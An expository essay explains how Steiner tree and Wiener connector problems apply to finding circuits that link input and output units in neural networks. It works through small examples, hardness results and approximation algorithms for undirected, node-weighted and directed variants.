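# Steiner trees and Wiener connectors for linking input and output units in neural networks

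## Neural networks as graphs and the task of linking chosen units

An artificial neural network is a function, usually very large, that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through many small calculations. The inputs might encode the words of an unfinished sentence, and the outputs the likelihood of each possible next word. Training sets the function's millions or billions of adjustable values, but leaves no record of what each one is for. One way to look for an explanation is to represent the network as a graph (a set of nodes with edges between them), mark a few inputs and outputs, and search for a small part of the graph that connects them.

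Graph theory has several precise versions of this search. The Steiner tree problem is to find the tree with the lowest total weight that joins a chosen set of nodes. A minimum Wiener connector is the joining subgraph with the smallest sum of distances between its nodes. In prize-collecting variants, a solution may omit a chosen node at a penalty. Most of the theory comes from graph algorithms and data mining, where the nodes are often people or proteins. Few researchers have applied it to trained neural networks.

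### From network to graph

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds later ones. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs.

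A network small enough to follow by hand has three inputs (a, b and c), two hidden units (h1 and h2) and one output (o). "Hidden" means only that a unit is neither an input nor an output. Every input feeds both hidden units and both hidden units feed o, which makes eight edges. Suppose the weights are these:

h1 = max(0, 5a + 5b + c)

h2 = max(0, a + b + 7c)

o = h1 + h2

If all three inputs equal 1, then h1 is 11, h2 is 9 and o is 20.

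The drawing of this network is its computation graph. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) define the term generally in *MINAR*, a toolbox for studying networks that take graphs as their input. A computation graph has one node for each component of the model, and an edge from one component to another whenever the output of the first is part of the input to the second. Here, "unit" means any such node. Edges have a direction, and in the networks discussed here they never form a loop, so every path eventually ends at an output.

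The definition leaves open what counts as a component. The analyst chooses the level of detail, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the units can be single neurons, whole blocks of neurons, or attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Coarse units keep the graph manageable. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used units such as heads and blocks and worked with 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Finer units make the graph grow quickly, because almost any unit can feed any later one. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* that the number of edges rises with the square of the number of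 nodes, so ten times as many units means roughly a hundred times as many edges.

Neurons have a second drawback, which is that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The software library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses learned features as units. An auxiliary model learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a much longer list of numbers, often 32 times as long or more, of which only a few are nonzero at any moment. Each entry is a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable thing, such as the end of a plural noun. Because the rewriting is imperfect, the library's graphs also contain "error" units that hold whatever the features failed to reproduce. A path through an error unit joins an input to an output but gives a reader little information.

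Even after fixing the units, researchers can choose the edges in different ways. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total that all later layers take as input, so many researchers, including Conmy and colleagues, draw edges between layers that are far apart. Two people can therefore draw the same model as different graphs, and a shortest path in one graph may not exist in the other.

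### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers propose as the part that carries out a given behaviour. For example, given the text "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small assigns higher probability to numbers above 17 than to lower ones. A proposed circuit for this behaviour consists of the heads and blocks, and the edges between them, that researchers think produce it.

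Testing such a claim requires ablation, which means overwriting the value of a unit or an edge to block the information it usually carries. The replacement may be zero, the average value over many texts, or the value from a corrupted text (for example, the same sentence with a year ending in 01, so that nearly any two-digit number is a sensible completion). The choice can affect the result. Haider and colleagues prefer corrupted texts because, they argue, zeros and averages put a model into states that don't occur in normal use, so the surviving circuit may reflect how the model compensates for damage. But on two small networks that implement a known algorithm, Conmy and colleagues got poor results with corrupted inputs and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

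An attribution score estimates how much a unit or edge contributes to a chosen output. In the small network, with all inputs at 1, replacing the signal on the edge from c to h2 with zero lowers the output from 20 to 13, so that edge scores 7. The same procedure gives 11 for the edge from h1 to o, 9 for the edge from h2 to o, 5 each for the edges from a and b to h1, and 1 each for the other three edges. It requires a separate run of the network for every edge, which is impractical for a large model. The usual shortcut, as He and colleagues explain, uses gradients (the rates at which the output changes as internal values change) to estimate every score at once from two forward runs and one backward pass.

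These estimates can be noisy. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputed scores on ten resampled sets of examples for a task where GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right person's name. About 9% of the edges were scored as helpful on some samples and harmful on others. Any method that turns these scores into edge costs has the same instability.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. It always depends on the inputs and the kind of ablation used. Agreement on a handful of inputs is weak evidence of agreement on others, and Hadad and colleagues warn that even a small change to an input can make the circuit and the model disagree.

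### The linking task

The task is to find a small connector for a chosen set of inputs and outputs, called terminals. A connector is a subgraph that contains all the terminals and is connected, meaning that selected edges lead from any selected unit to any other if one ignores the arrows. The term comes from *The Minimum Wiener Connector Problem* by Ruchansky, Bonchi and colleagues (2015), who were interested in social and biological networks. One of their examples is deciding which other people doctors should monitor, given some patients with a viral disease. They describe a connector as a subgraph that "explains" the links among the chosen nodes, and they put the word in quotation marks themselves. A connector describes only the shape of a graph. Proposing it as a circuit adds a claim about what that part of the model does, and this claim needs the same tests as it would for any other candidate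 circuit.

Keeping the edges with the highest attribution scores is simpler than also requiring them to connect, but it can leave an important unit without input. In the small network, the top three edges are h1 to o, h2 to o, and c to h2. This selection includes h1 but no edge that leads into it, so it shows that h1 matters but not what drives it. If one runs the selection as a network of its own, with zeros everywhere else, h1 receives nothing and produces nothing. The edge with the highest score, h1 to o, then carries no signal, and the output is 7.

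A cutoff can also cause the opposite fault, leaving a unit with an incoming edge but no outgoing ones. Suppose a unit has a total effect of 20 on the output, spread evenly over forty outgoing edges. Each outgoing edge scores 0.5, while an edge into the unit may score as high as 20. A cutoff of 1 would then keep that incoming edge and discard all forty outgoing edges.

He and colleagues report that picking the top-scoring edges, or growing a circuit greedily from the output, often gives disconnected pieces or edges that lead nowhere, which then need pruning. They instead build circuits from complete paths between inputs and outputs, so the result can always run as a subnetwork.

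For a graph with one source and one target, Nikankin and colleagues express the requirement as two local rules. Every selected unit except the source must have a selected edge coming in, and every selected unit except the target must have one going out. It may seem surprising that this is enough, since neither rule mentions paths. But walk backwards from any selected unit along selected edges. The graph has no loops, so the walk has to stop somewhere, and the source is the only place where it can. The same argument run forwards ends at the target. (With several terminals, one must also require that each of them is in the selection.)

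### Two connectors and no winner

Suppose the terminals of the small network are a, b, c and o. One solution, which we call the h1 connector, links a, b and c to o through h1. It has four edges: a to h1, b to h1, c to h1, and h1 to o. Another solution, which we call the split connector, links a and b to o through h1, and c to o through h2. It has five edges: a to h1, b to h1, c to h2, h1 to o, and h2 to o.

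The h1 connector is smaller than the split connector and more compact, since no two of its units are more than two steps apart. In the split connector, the shortest route from a to c takes four steps, through h1, o and h2. Someone who wants a simple picture will probably choose the h1 connector.

Someone who cares about faithfulness will prefer the split connector, because its output is closer to the full network's. When all inputs are 1 and everything left out is set to zero, the full network outputs 20, the split connector 17 and the h1 connector 11. The gap is proportionally wider when c is 1 and a and b are 0, with the full network giving 8, the split connector 7 and the h1 connector only 1. The h1 connector joins c to the output, but through an edge that carries little of c's influence.

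The best connector depends on the edge costs. If every edge costs 1, the h1 connector costs 4 and the split connector costs 5, but the h1 connector's mirror image through h2 also costs 4, so the choice between those two is arbitrary. If each edge costs 1 divided by its attribution score, so that more influential edges have lower costs, the split connector is better, with a total of about 0.74 compared with 1.49 for the h1 connector. The whole network is also a connector, but a useless one, so one has to specify in advance whether a solution should minimise total cost, the distances among its units, or cost plus penalties for terminals left out.

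### Hard problems and approximate answers

Once the objective is fixed, trying every possible choice of hidden units is practical only for small networks. The number of choices grows from four with two hidden units to about 2 × 10^90 with three hundred, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model has far more than three hundred units.

A cleverer method might avoid most of that work, but many problems of this kind are NP-hard, which is good reason to doubt that any method can solve them quickly on every input. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, however hard the proof is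 to find. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers think no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it. Ruchansky and colleagues showed that finding a minimum Wiener connector is NP-hard.

People often explain "NP-hard" as "needs exponential time", but that is a stronger claim than NP-hardness itself. It relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the new algorithms, which run in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n) for n variables. This is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, so the case for calling NP-hard problems hard still stands.

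It is also unclear how much the new algorithms help when a solution has to be connected. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) covers a group of graph problems, all but one of which require a connected solution, and reports no known way to extend the speed-up to them. Connection is a property of the whole solution, and encoding it as a logic puzzle takes many variables. A natural encoding records each node's parent in a tree. With 1,000 nodes, each parent takes about ten yes-or-no variables to record, so the puzzle has some 10,000 variables, enough to cancel the speed-up.

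In practice, one has to give up the best possible answer, polynomial running time, or the ability to handle every input, according to the lecture slides *Approximation Algorithms* (Wayne, 2005). An approximation algorithm gives up the best answer but guarantees a limit on how far off its answer can be. This limit is expressed as the approximation ratio, an upper bound on the value being minimized in the algorithm's answer divided by the smallest possible value. A ratio of 2 means that the answer's value is never more than twice the minimum, on any input. Proving this takes some ingenuity because the proof has to compare the answer with an unknown optimum.

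An approximation ratio limits only the cost of the connector an algorithm returns. With every edge at cost 1, the minimum-cost connector for a, b, c and o costs 4, so an algorithm with a ratio of 2 may return any connector that costs up to 8, which is the cost of the entire network.

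## Steiner trees: the cheapest subgraph that joins the chosen units

Stated formally, the Steiner tree problem starts from an undirected graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of units and E the set of edges, a positive number cost(e) for each edge e, and a set R of terminals. Among all trees T in G that contain every terminal, the task is to find one with the smallest

cost(T) = Σ cost(e), summed over the edges e of T.

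A tree is a connected graph without cycles. We can consider only trees, because deleting one edge of a cycle keeps a connector connected and reduces the total being minimized. The units of T that are not terminals are its Steiner nodes.

Since arrows don't count, a tree may run from one input up to a hidden unit and down again to another input, although no signal travels that way. (A version that respects the arrows exists, and is harder to approximate.)

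In the small network, every edge has cost 1, and the h1 connector joins the four terminals with four edges. No tree can use fewer, because no edge joins two terminals directly, so each terminal needs its own edge.

The problem began in geometry. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat asked for the point whose distances to the corners of a triangle have the smallest sum. In the nineteenth, Joseph Diez Gergonne asked for the shortest set of line segments that joins any number of points in a plane, as Li, Wu and Liu (2025) recount in *The Steiner Tree Problem*. The problem came to be named after Jakob Steiner, a Swiss geometer, through a 1941 book by Richard Courant and Herbert Robbins. In the graph version, the connections can meet only at existing nodes, rather than anywhere in the plane.

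Dalhousie University's course notes *18.2. Steiner Tree* introduce the problem with two easy special cases. With only two terminals, the answer is the shortest path between them, which can be found by exploring outwards from one terminal in order of distance. If every node is a terminal, the answer is the minimum spanning tree, the tree with the lowest total edge weight that contains all the nodes. It can be built by going through the edges from lowest to highest weight and keeping each one unless it closes a cycle.

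Between these extremes, the only difficulty is choosing the Steiner nodes. Once the right ones are known, a minimum spanning tree on them and the terminals solves the problem.

### Why choosing the Steiner nodes is hard

Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. According to *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (Johnson, 2012), his paper was the first to show how widely this kind of hardness occurs. Strictly, the term "NP-complete" applies to the yes-or-no version of the problem, which asks whether some tree has a total weight no greater than a given limit.

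A standard proof that the Steiner tree problem is NP-hard starts from a problem known to be NP-complete. Given N items and a list of three-item groups, can one pick groups so that every item is in exactly one of them? The proof turns this into a Steiner tree problem on a graph with a node for each item, a node for each group, and one extra node called the root. Edges of weight 1 join each group to its three items and to the root. The terminals are the items and the root.

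A tree that contains all N items, the root and s groups has N + 1 + s nodes and so N + s edges. Every item needs at least one of its groups in the tree, so s is at least N/3, and it equals N/3 only if the chosen groups don't overlap. A tree with 4N/3 edges therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast algorithm for Steiner trees would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The graph in this proof is shaped like a neural network with one hidden layer. The items are inputs, the groups are hidden units that each read three inputs, and the root is the output. So the problem is already hard for shallow, sparse networks. It becomes trivial if the layers are fully connected and all edges have the same cost, because any single hidden unit then connects all the chosen units. It becomes hard again if edges are missing or have unequal costs.

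### Building a tree from shortest paths

A simple algorithm always gets within a factor of 2 of the optimum:

1. Compute the shortest distance between every pair of terminals.
2. Draw a new graph with only the terminals in it and an edge between every two of them, priced at their distance. Find its minimum spanning tree.
3. Replace each edge of that spanning tree with a shortest path in the original graph.
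4. If the paths form cycles, delete edges until none remain. Then delete any Steiner node that has only one edge, and repeat until no such dead ends are left.

In the small network, if every edge has weight 1, any two terminals are 2 apart, through h1 or h2. The spanning tree in step 2 therefore has three edges of weight 2, for a total of 6. Suppose these edges join a, b and c to o. If all three paths go through h1, they share the edge from h1 to o and form the optimal tree, which has four edges. If the paths from a and b go through h1 but the path from c goes through h2, they form a tree with five edges, and step 4 deletes none of them.

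That five-edge tree is the more faithful split connector, but only by luck. The algorithm could just as well have routed a and b through h2 and c through h1, which also uses five edges. With all inputs at 1 and everything outside the tree set to zero, this second tree outputs 3, while the full network outputs 20.

The proof of the factor of 2 compares the spanning tree with an optimal tree, but doesn't require finding the optimal tree. A walk around the optimal tree that crosses each edge twice and returns to its start is twice as long as the tree. If there are k terminals, their first visits divide the walk into k stretches. Removing the longest stretch leaves a chain through all the terminals, with length at most 2(1 − 1/k) times the optimum. Each stretch is at least as long as the shortest distance between its ends, so the total length of the minimum spanning tree on those distances is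 at most that of the chain. For the small network, k is 4 and the optimum is 4, so the bound is 6, which is exactly the length of the spanning tree before its overlapping paths are merged.

The algorithm can reach the bound on wide networks even after step 4. Suppose a network has 50 inputs, one output and a fully connected layer of at least 50 hidden units, every edge has length 1, and all the inputs and the output are terminals. Again every two terminals are 2 apart. The optimal tree runs through one hidden unit and has 51 edges, but the algorithm may connect each input to the output through a different hidden unit, which gives 100 edges. The example isn't contrived, since dense layers produce equal distances everywhere. A variant that adds terminals one at a time, each by the shortest path to the tree built so far, avoids this problem because once one path runs through a hidden unit, every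 other input is only one step from the tree. In general, though, its guarantee is still no better than a factor of 2.

Ties are not the only cause of error. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Optimal Steiner Trees using Graph Neural Network Assisted Monte Carlo Tree*, give an example with three terminals that are each 5 apart by direct edges, and a fourth node whose edges to the three cost 9 in total. The best tree uses the fourth node and costs 9. The algorithm never considers that node, because it is on no shortest path between terminals, and returns a tree that costs 10. Ahmed and colleagues trained a neural network to suggest such overlooked nodes and combined it with a search over possible additions. Their method consistently beat the shortest-path algorithm on many types of graph and often found the optimum. (The neural network there is a tool for solving Steiner problems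 on other graphs. The study does not look for Steiner trees inside it.)

### Exact answers for a few terminals

With three terminals, the exact answer is easy to find. Their paths must meet at some unit p (possibly one of the terminals), so one can compute the distance from each terminal to every unit and choose the p with the smallest total distance to the three terminals.

Stuart Dreyfus and Robert Wagner extended this idea to any number of terminals in 1971. Their method is a dynamic programme, meaning that it solves small versions of the problem first, stores the answers and combines them into larger ones. Write W(Y) for the cost of the cheapest tree that contains all the units in a set Y. For two units, W is just the shortest distance. For a larger set, single out one member q and call the rest X. Björklund, Husfeldt and colleagues, in *Fourier meets Möbius*, give the recursion in two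 lines:

W({q} ∪ X) = min over all units p of [ W({p, q}) + g_p(X) ]

g_p(X) = min over all ways to split X into two nonempty parts D and X \ D of [ W({p} ∪ D) + W({p} ∪ (X \ D)) ]

The optimal tree follows a path from q to a unit p, where it branches. The part beyond p divides into two smaller trees, and each must itself be optimal, or one could replace it with a cheaper one. In the small network, with q = o, X = {a, b, c} and p = h1, the path from o to h1 costs 1, the tree joining h1 and a costs 1, and the tree joining h1, b and c costs 2, for a total of 4.

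The method takes about 3^k·n + 2^k·n² + nm steps for k terminals, n units and m edges, ignoring logarithmic factors. The 3^k arises because each terminal can be in D, in the rest of X, or outside X. Only k appears in an exponent, so each extra terminal can triple the time, while doubling the number of units multiplies it by at most about eight.

Suppose a network has 1,000 units and a computer performs a billion steps per second. With 3 terminals, the exponential terms total about 8 million steps, and computing the shortest paths takes longer. With 10 terminals, they total about 1.1 billion steps, which takes seconds. With 50 terminals, the first term alone is about 7 × 10^26 steps, or 23 billion years, and the table of stored answers needs around 10^18 entries. An exact solution is therefore practical for a handful of inputs and one output, even in a fairly large graph, but not when every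 word of a long paragraph is a terminal.

Faster versions exist, but they are still too slow for 50 terminals. Björklund and colleagues reduced 3^k to 2^k for edge costs that are small whole numbers, and suggested that this might help in practice above about 25 terminals. With 50 terminals, their algorithm would still take about 36,000 years on the same imaginary computer. Its running time also grows in proportion to the largest edge cost, which is a drawback if the costs come from attribution scores, because rounding them finely produces large whole numbers. Other algorithms get close to 2^k for arbitrary costs, but their running times grow with very high powers of n. *Mind the Gap. Doubling Constant Parametrization of Weighted Problems* (2026) lists running times of 2.5^k·n^14.2 and 2.1^k·n^57.6. *Solving the Steiner Tree Problem with few Terminals* (2020) develops a more practical approach,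 which combines the Dreyfus–Wagner recursion with lower bounds on the remaining cost so that the search can concentrate on promising partial trees.

The recursion also adapts to extra conditions on the shape of the tree. *Terminal Steiner tree problem* (2026) uses it for a version in which every terminal must be a leaf, a node with only one edge. In a neural network, this rules out trees that pass through one input to reach another, or whose branches meet only at an output. In the small network, it would leave only the two four-edge trees and exclude the more faithful split connector, whose two halves meet only at o.

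General-purpose solvers sometimes do much better than these worst-case figures suggest. In *Computing Steiner Trees using Graph Neural Networks*, Ahmed, Turja and colleagues (2021) wrote about 40,000 random Steiner problems as integer programs (linear constraints with whole-number variables) and gave the solver up to four hours for each. The graphs had 10 to 200 nodes, of which up to 80% were terminals. The solver finished every problem from three of the four random models and over 99% from the fourth. The reason is not well understood, and Karp (2010), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, a reprint of the 1972 paper with a new introduction, calls the success of many heuristics on NP-hard problems a mystery. These results are limited evidence for neural networks, because even a coarse graph of GPT-2 Small has 32,000 edges, and random graphs may not resemble it.

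### From a ratio of 2 to 1.39

The shortest-path algorithm considers terminals two at a time, so it can miss a unit that serves many of them at once. Better approximation algorithms work with larger pieces. Byrka, Grandoni and colleagues define a component in *Steiner Tree Approximation via Iterative Randomized Rounding* as a tree whose leaves are exactly the terminals in it. Any Steiner tree without dead ends splits into components when cut at every terminal that has more than one edge. The h1 connector is a single component. The split connector has two, one for a, b and o and one for c and o.

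Their algorithm first gives each possible component C an amount x_C, which can be a fraction, and minimises the total of cost(C)·x_C. To ensure that the components connect, it chooses one terminal as the root and directs each component towards one of its terminals. For every group of terminals that excludes the root, the amounts of the components leading out of the group must add up to at least 1. This is a linear program, a kind of problem with efficient solution methods. The optimal tree satisfies all the conditions with amounts of 0 and 1, so the minimum total is at most the cost of that tree.

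The algorithm next turns the fractional solution into a tree. It picks a component at random, with probability proportional to its amount in that solution, and adds it to the answer. It then merges the component's terminals into one, solves the linear program again for the smaller problem, and repeats these steps until only one terminal is left.

The ratio comes from a bound on how long the edges of the optimal tree remain necessary. Let M be the sum of the amounts. In each round, the expected cost of the chosen component is at most 1/M of the cost of the part of the optimal tree that is still needed. Each new component makes some of that tree's edges redundant by joining terminals that those edges used to join. Byrka and colleagues show that, on average, an edge stays necessary for at most about M × ln 4 rounds. The expected total cost is therefore at most ln 4 (about 1.39) times the optimum.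 The full ratio is ln 4 + ε, where ε is any positive number fixed in advance.

Most of the running time comes from making ε small. There are too many possible components to list them all, so the algorithm uses only those with a limited number of terminals. Byrka and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that a limit of 2^r terminals per component raises the cost of the best solution by a factor of at most 1 + 1/r. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% thus requires components with up to 1,024 terminals. With 50 terminals and at most 8 per component, there are more than 600 million sets of terminals to consider, and the guarantee is only about 1.85. With ten terminals, one could list every component, but Dreyfus–Wagner already gives the exact answer at that size. For linking units in a neural network, the ratio of 1.39 is more a theoretical result than a reason to choose this algorithm.

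No better ratio was known by late 2026. Paschmanns and Traub (2026), in *The Bidirected Cut Relaxation for Steiner Tree*, describe ln 4 + ε as the best known and mention a newer local search algorithm with the same ratio. *Pairwise Reconnection for Cost-Distance Steiner Trees*, from November 2026, still uses 1.3863 as its starting guarantee. Approximating the optimum within a factor below 96/95 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tree within 1% of the optimum unless P = NP. Under that assumption, the best achievable ratio lies somewhere between about 1.01 and 1.39, but its exact value is unknown.

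Networks with one hidden layer have a better approximation guarantee. If all the inputs and outputs are terminals, no edge joins two Steiner nodes, and Byrka and colleagues prove a ratio of 73/60 + ε, or about 1.22, for such graphs. *Matroids and Integrality Gaps for Hypergraphic Steiner Tree Relaxations* (Goemans and Olver, 2011) shows that the optimal tree on these graphs also costs at most 73/60 times the value of the linear program. The condition fails if the network has a second hidden layer or if even one connected input is not a terminal.

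A linear program can also help judge a tree found by another method. The program's value can't exceed the cost of the best tree, so the gap between that value and the given tree's cost limits how much the tree could be improved. How tight this limit is depends on the program. The most obvious program assigns an amount to each edge and requires that, whenever the nodes are divided into two groups that each contain a terminal, the amounts on the edges between the groups total at least 1. On a ring of ten terminals where every edge costs 1, an amount of 1/2 on each edge is enough, because any division cuts at least two edges. The program's value is therefore 5, while the best tree costs 9.

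The program that Paschmanns and Traub study replaces each edge with two opposite arrows and requires enough capacity to send a flow of 1 from each terminal to a root. On the ring it gives the correct value of 9. They prove that the optimum is at most 1.898 times the program's value, improving on the previous bound of 1.9988. The largest ratio in any known example is 1.2. The program is also far smaller than the one with components. In the small network its value is 4, so the five-edge tree is at most 25% above the optimum.

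### Counting units instead of edges

Someone working out what each part of a connector does will probably care more about the number of hidden units than the number of edges. When every edge has weight 1, the same trees minimize both, because a tree has one edge fewer than it has nodes. But a good approximation ratio for edges doesn't guarantee a good one for hidden units. In the network with 50 inputs, the tree with 100 edges is within a factor of 2 of the optimal 51, but it contains 50 hidden units when one is enough. The ratio for edges stays low because both totals include the edges that any solution needs to connect the terminals.

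The node-weighted Steiner tree problem assigns costs to nodes. Terminals have zero cost, and the aim is to minimise the total cost of the Steiner nodes. If each hidden unit has a cost of 1, the total is the number of hidden units in the tree. Units that are harder to interpret, such as the error units in a graph of learned features, can have higher costs. Edge costs can be included by placing an extra node in the middle of each edge and giving it the edge's cost.

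The node-weighted version is much harder to approximate, as the graph from the NP-completeness proof shows. Let the groups be of any size, and give each group node a weight of 1. Every item must belong to at least one chosen group, and the weight of the tree is the number of chosen groups. Finding the lightest tree is then the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest groups that together contain all the items. Any approximation algorithm for node-weighted Steiner trees would therefore approximate set cover with the same ratio. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover with N items can guarantee a ratio of 0.99 ln N, or any other fixed fraction of ln N. The value of ln N is about 3.9 for 50 items and 6.9 for 1,000. The same graph is easier to approximate in the edge-weighted version because every solution includes the N edges to the items, which makes the relative difference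 between solutions smaller.

An algorithm by Philip Klein and R. Ravi comes within a constant factor of this limit. *Stochastic Gradient Meets Randomized Rounding* (2026) describes its ratio, which grows with the logarithm of the number of terminals, as the best possible. The algorithm starts with each terminal as a separate piece. It then finds the spider, a central node with paths to several pieces, that has the lowest cost per piece joined. It merges those pieces into one and repeats. The guarantee holds because any optimal tree splits into spiders, and at least one of them must have a cost per piece no higher than the tree's average.

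On the network with 50 inputs, the first spider is a single hidden unit joined to all 51 terminals, and the algorithm stops with the optimal answer. It can miss the optimum when each hidden unit reads only some of the inputs. Suppose there are 14 inputs in two sets of 7, with a hidden unit for each set. Three more hidden units read 8, 4 and 2 inputs, without overlap, each taking half from each set. All five feed the output and cost 1 each. The two original units are enough to join every input to the output, but the algorithm first picks the unit with 8 inputs, which joins the most terminals. That leaves 3 inputs in each set, so the unit with 4 now joins more terminals than either original unit, and after that the unit with 2 does too. The algorithm ends with three hidden units instead of two. Extending the pattern to 30 inputs gives four instead of two, and each further doubling adds one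 more.

How often a real network produces such patterns depends on how the analyst turns it into a graph. If every connection counts as an edge, one hidden unit may connect to all the inputs, and finding a tree with few units is easy but uninformative. If the analyst first removes edges with low attribution scores, each unit stays connected to only some of the inputs, and the problem becomes much more like set cover.

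## Steiner problems when edges have direction, layers and learned weights

Ignoring edge direction can produce a tree that doesn't carry every input's signal to the output. Suppose a new network has inputs a, b and c and an output o. A hidden unit g reads all three inputs but has no edge to o, perhaps because it feeds only some other output. Three more hidden units, p, q and r, read a, b and c respectively, and each feeds o. If every edge costs 1, a minimum-cost undirected tree joins a, b and c to g and joins a to o through p, at a total cost of 5. On this tree, the route from b to o goes forward to g, backward to a, and forward again through p. If the tree were run as a network, the output would not depend on b or c, because their values stop at g.

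Giving every input a forward path to o requires p, q and r and takes six edges, one more than the undirected tree. The gap grows with depth. Suppose each of 50 inputs has its own ten-edge route to o, and one dead-end unit receives edges from all 50. An undirected tree can join the inputs through the dead-end unit and reach o by a single route, using 60 edges. A solution that follows edge directions needs all 50 routes, or 500 edges.

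### Directed trees and forests

*O(log²k / log log k)-Approximation Algorithm for Directed Steiner Tree* (Grandoni, Laekhanukit and Li, 2018) studies the directed Steiner tree problem. Given a directed graph with a cost on each edge, a root and k terminals, the problem is to find the cheapest tree that contains a directed path from the root to every terminal. Signals in a neural network run the other way, from many inputs to one output, so one reverses every edge, takes the output as the root and the inputs as terminals, and restores the original directions in the solution.

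In the resulting tree, every unit except the output has exactly one outgoing edge, so each input has only one route to the output. In the small network of the earlier sections, a reaches o through both h1 and h2, but a directed Steiner tree cannot contain both routes. If a hidden unit is chosen as an extra terminal, the definition guarantees a path from that unit to the output, but not an edge into the unit.

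The Dreyfus–Wagner recursion still works with directed distances, so exact answers remain practical for a handful of inputs and one output.

With several outputs, the corresponding problem is directed Steiner forest. *Length-Constrained Network Design in Planar Digraphs* (Chekuri and Jain, 2026) defines it by a list of source–sink pairs. The goal is to find the subgraph with the lowest total edge weight that contains a path from each source to its sink. The choice of pairs affects both the size of the problem and whether the solution is connected. Pairing each of 50 inputs with each of ten outputs gives 500 pairs. Pairing input a only with output o1 and input b only with output o2 may give two separate pieces, which do not form a connector.

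Despite the problem's name, the solution need not be a forest. Suppose inputs a and b must both reach outputs o1 and o2, one hidden unit receives both inputs but feeds only o1, and another receives both but feeds only o2. The solution then needs all six edges, and four of them form a ring if one ignores direction. If each input only has to reach at least one output, adding an extra root that every output feeds through a zero-cost edge turns the task back into a directed Steiner tree problem.

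### The fewest hidden units

Minimising the number of Steiner nodes is as hard as set cover, even in undirected graphs. Minimising total edge cost becomes as hard as set cover when the edges are directed.

Consider a network with six inputs, a to f, and one hidden layer. Hidden unit x receives input from a, b and c, unit y from c and d, and unit z from d, e and f. All three connect to the output. Let edges from the inputs have length 0 and edges into the output have length 1. If we ignore edge direction, the shortest tree linking all six inputs to the output has total length 1, because the hidden units are already connected through c and d and only one of them needs an edge to the output. If we respect direction, every input must feed a hidden unit whose own edge to the output is in the solution, so the minimum total length is 2, using x and z.

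In general, the directed cost is the number of hidden units in the solution, and a set of hidden units is valid exactly when every input feeds at least one of them. This is set cover again, so the same limit on the approximation ratio applies, about ln N for N inputs. For undirected trees with edge costs, a ratio of about 1.39 is achievable.

For a network with one hidden layer and N inputs, repeatedly adding the hidden unit connected to the most inputs not yet joined gives an approximation ratio of at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 4.5 for 50 inputs.

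### Approximation and the role of depth

The simplest algorithm for deeper networks takes a shortest path from each input to the output and merges the paths. Each path is at most as long as the total length of the optimal tree, so with k inputs the result is at most k times as long as the optimal tree. The method does poorly when many inputs could share a slightly longer route.

Alexander Zelikovsky's recursive greedy algorithm, which Moses Charikar and colleagues later refined, searches for such sharing. At its second level, it tries every unit v as a hub with every number j of inputs. It adds the length of the shortest path from v to the output to the lengths of the shortest paths to v from its j nearest inputs, then divides by j. It keeps the combination with the smallest length per input, sets those inputs aside and repeats. Each higher level joins inputs to hubs through trees from the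 level below instead of separate paths, which allows one more stage of merging and multiplies the running time by a power of n.

According to Chekuri and Jain, the recursive algorithm with d levels has a ratio of O(d²·k^(1/d)·log k) and runs in n^O(d) time. The O notation hides constant factors, so the formula mainly describes growth for large k. For 50 inputs, if the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the lowest ratio is about 110, at two levels. Merging shortest paths already guarantees a ratio of 50. The recursive algorithm may well find better trees in practice, but its general guarantee gives no reason to expect them at this size.

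Shallow networks have a better guarantee. If the number of layers is fixed, the recursive greedy algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of O(log k) in polynomial time. The set cover argument shows that this ratio can be improved by at most a constant factor, so little theoretical improvement is possible for networks with one or two hidden layers.

A linear program can reach a similar ratio. In *A simple Path-based LP Relaxation for Directed Steiner Tree*, Pashkovich, Pozzi and Sanità (2026) consider graphs with ℓ steps from root to terminals, in which edges join only neighbouring layers. Their program assigns an amount to every path that starts at the root. The amounts on the paths to each terminal must total at least 1. For any one terminal, the total amount on a path's continuations to that terminal cannot exceed the path's own amount. They prove that the minimum tree weight is at most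 O(ℓ log k) times the program's optimal value.

The more obvious program, with one amount per edge, can be off by a factor of order √k, even on graphs with a fixed number of layers, so its value is a poor benchmark for a directed tree.

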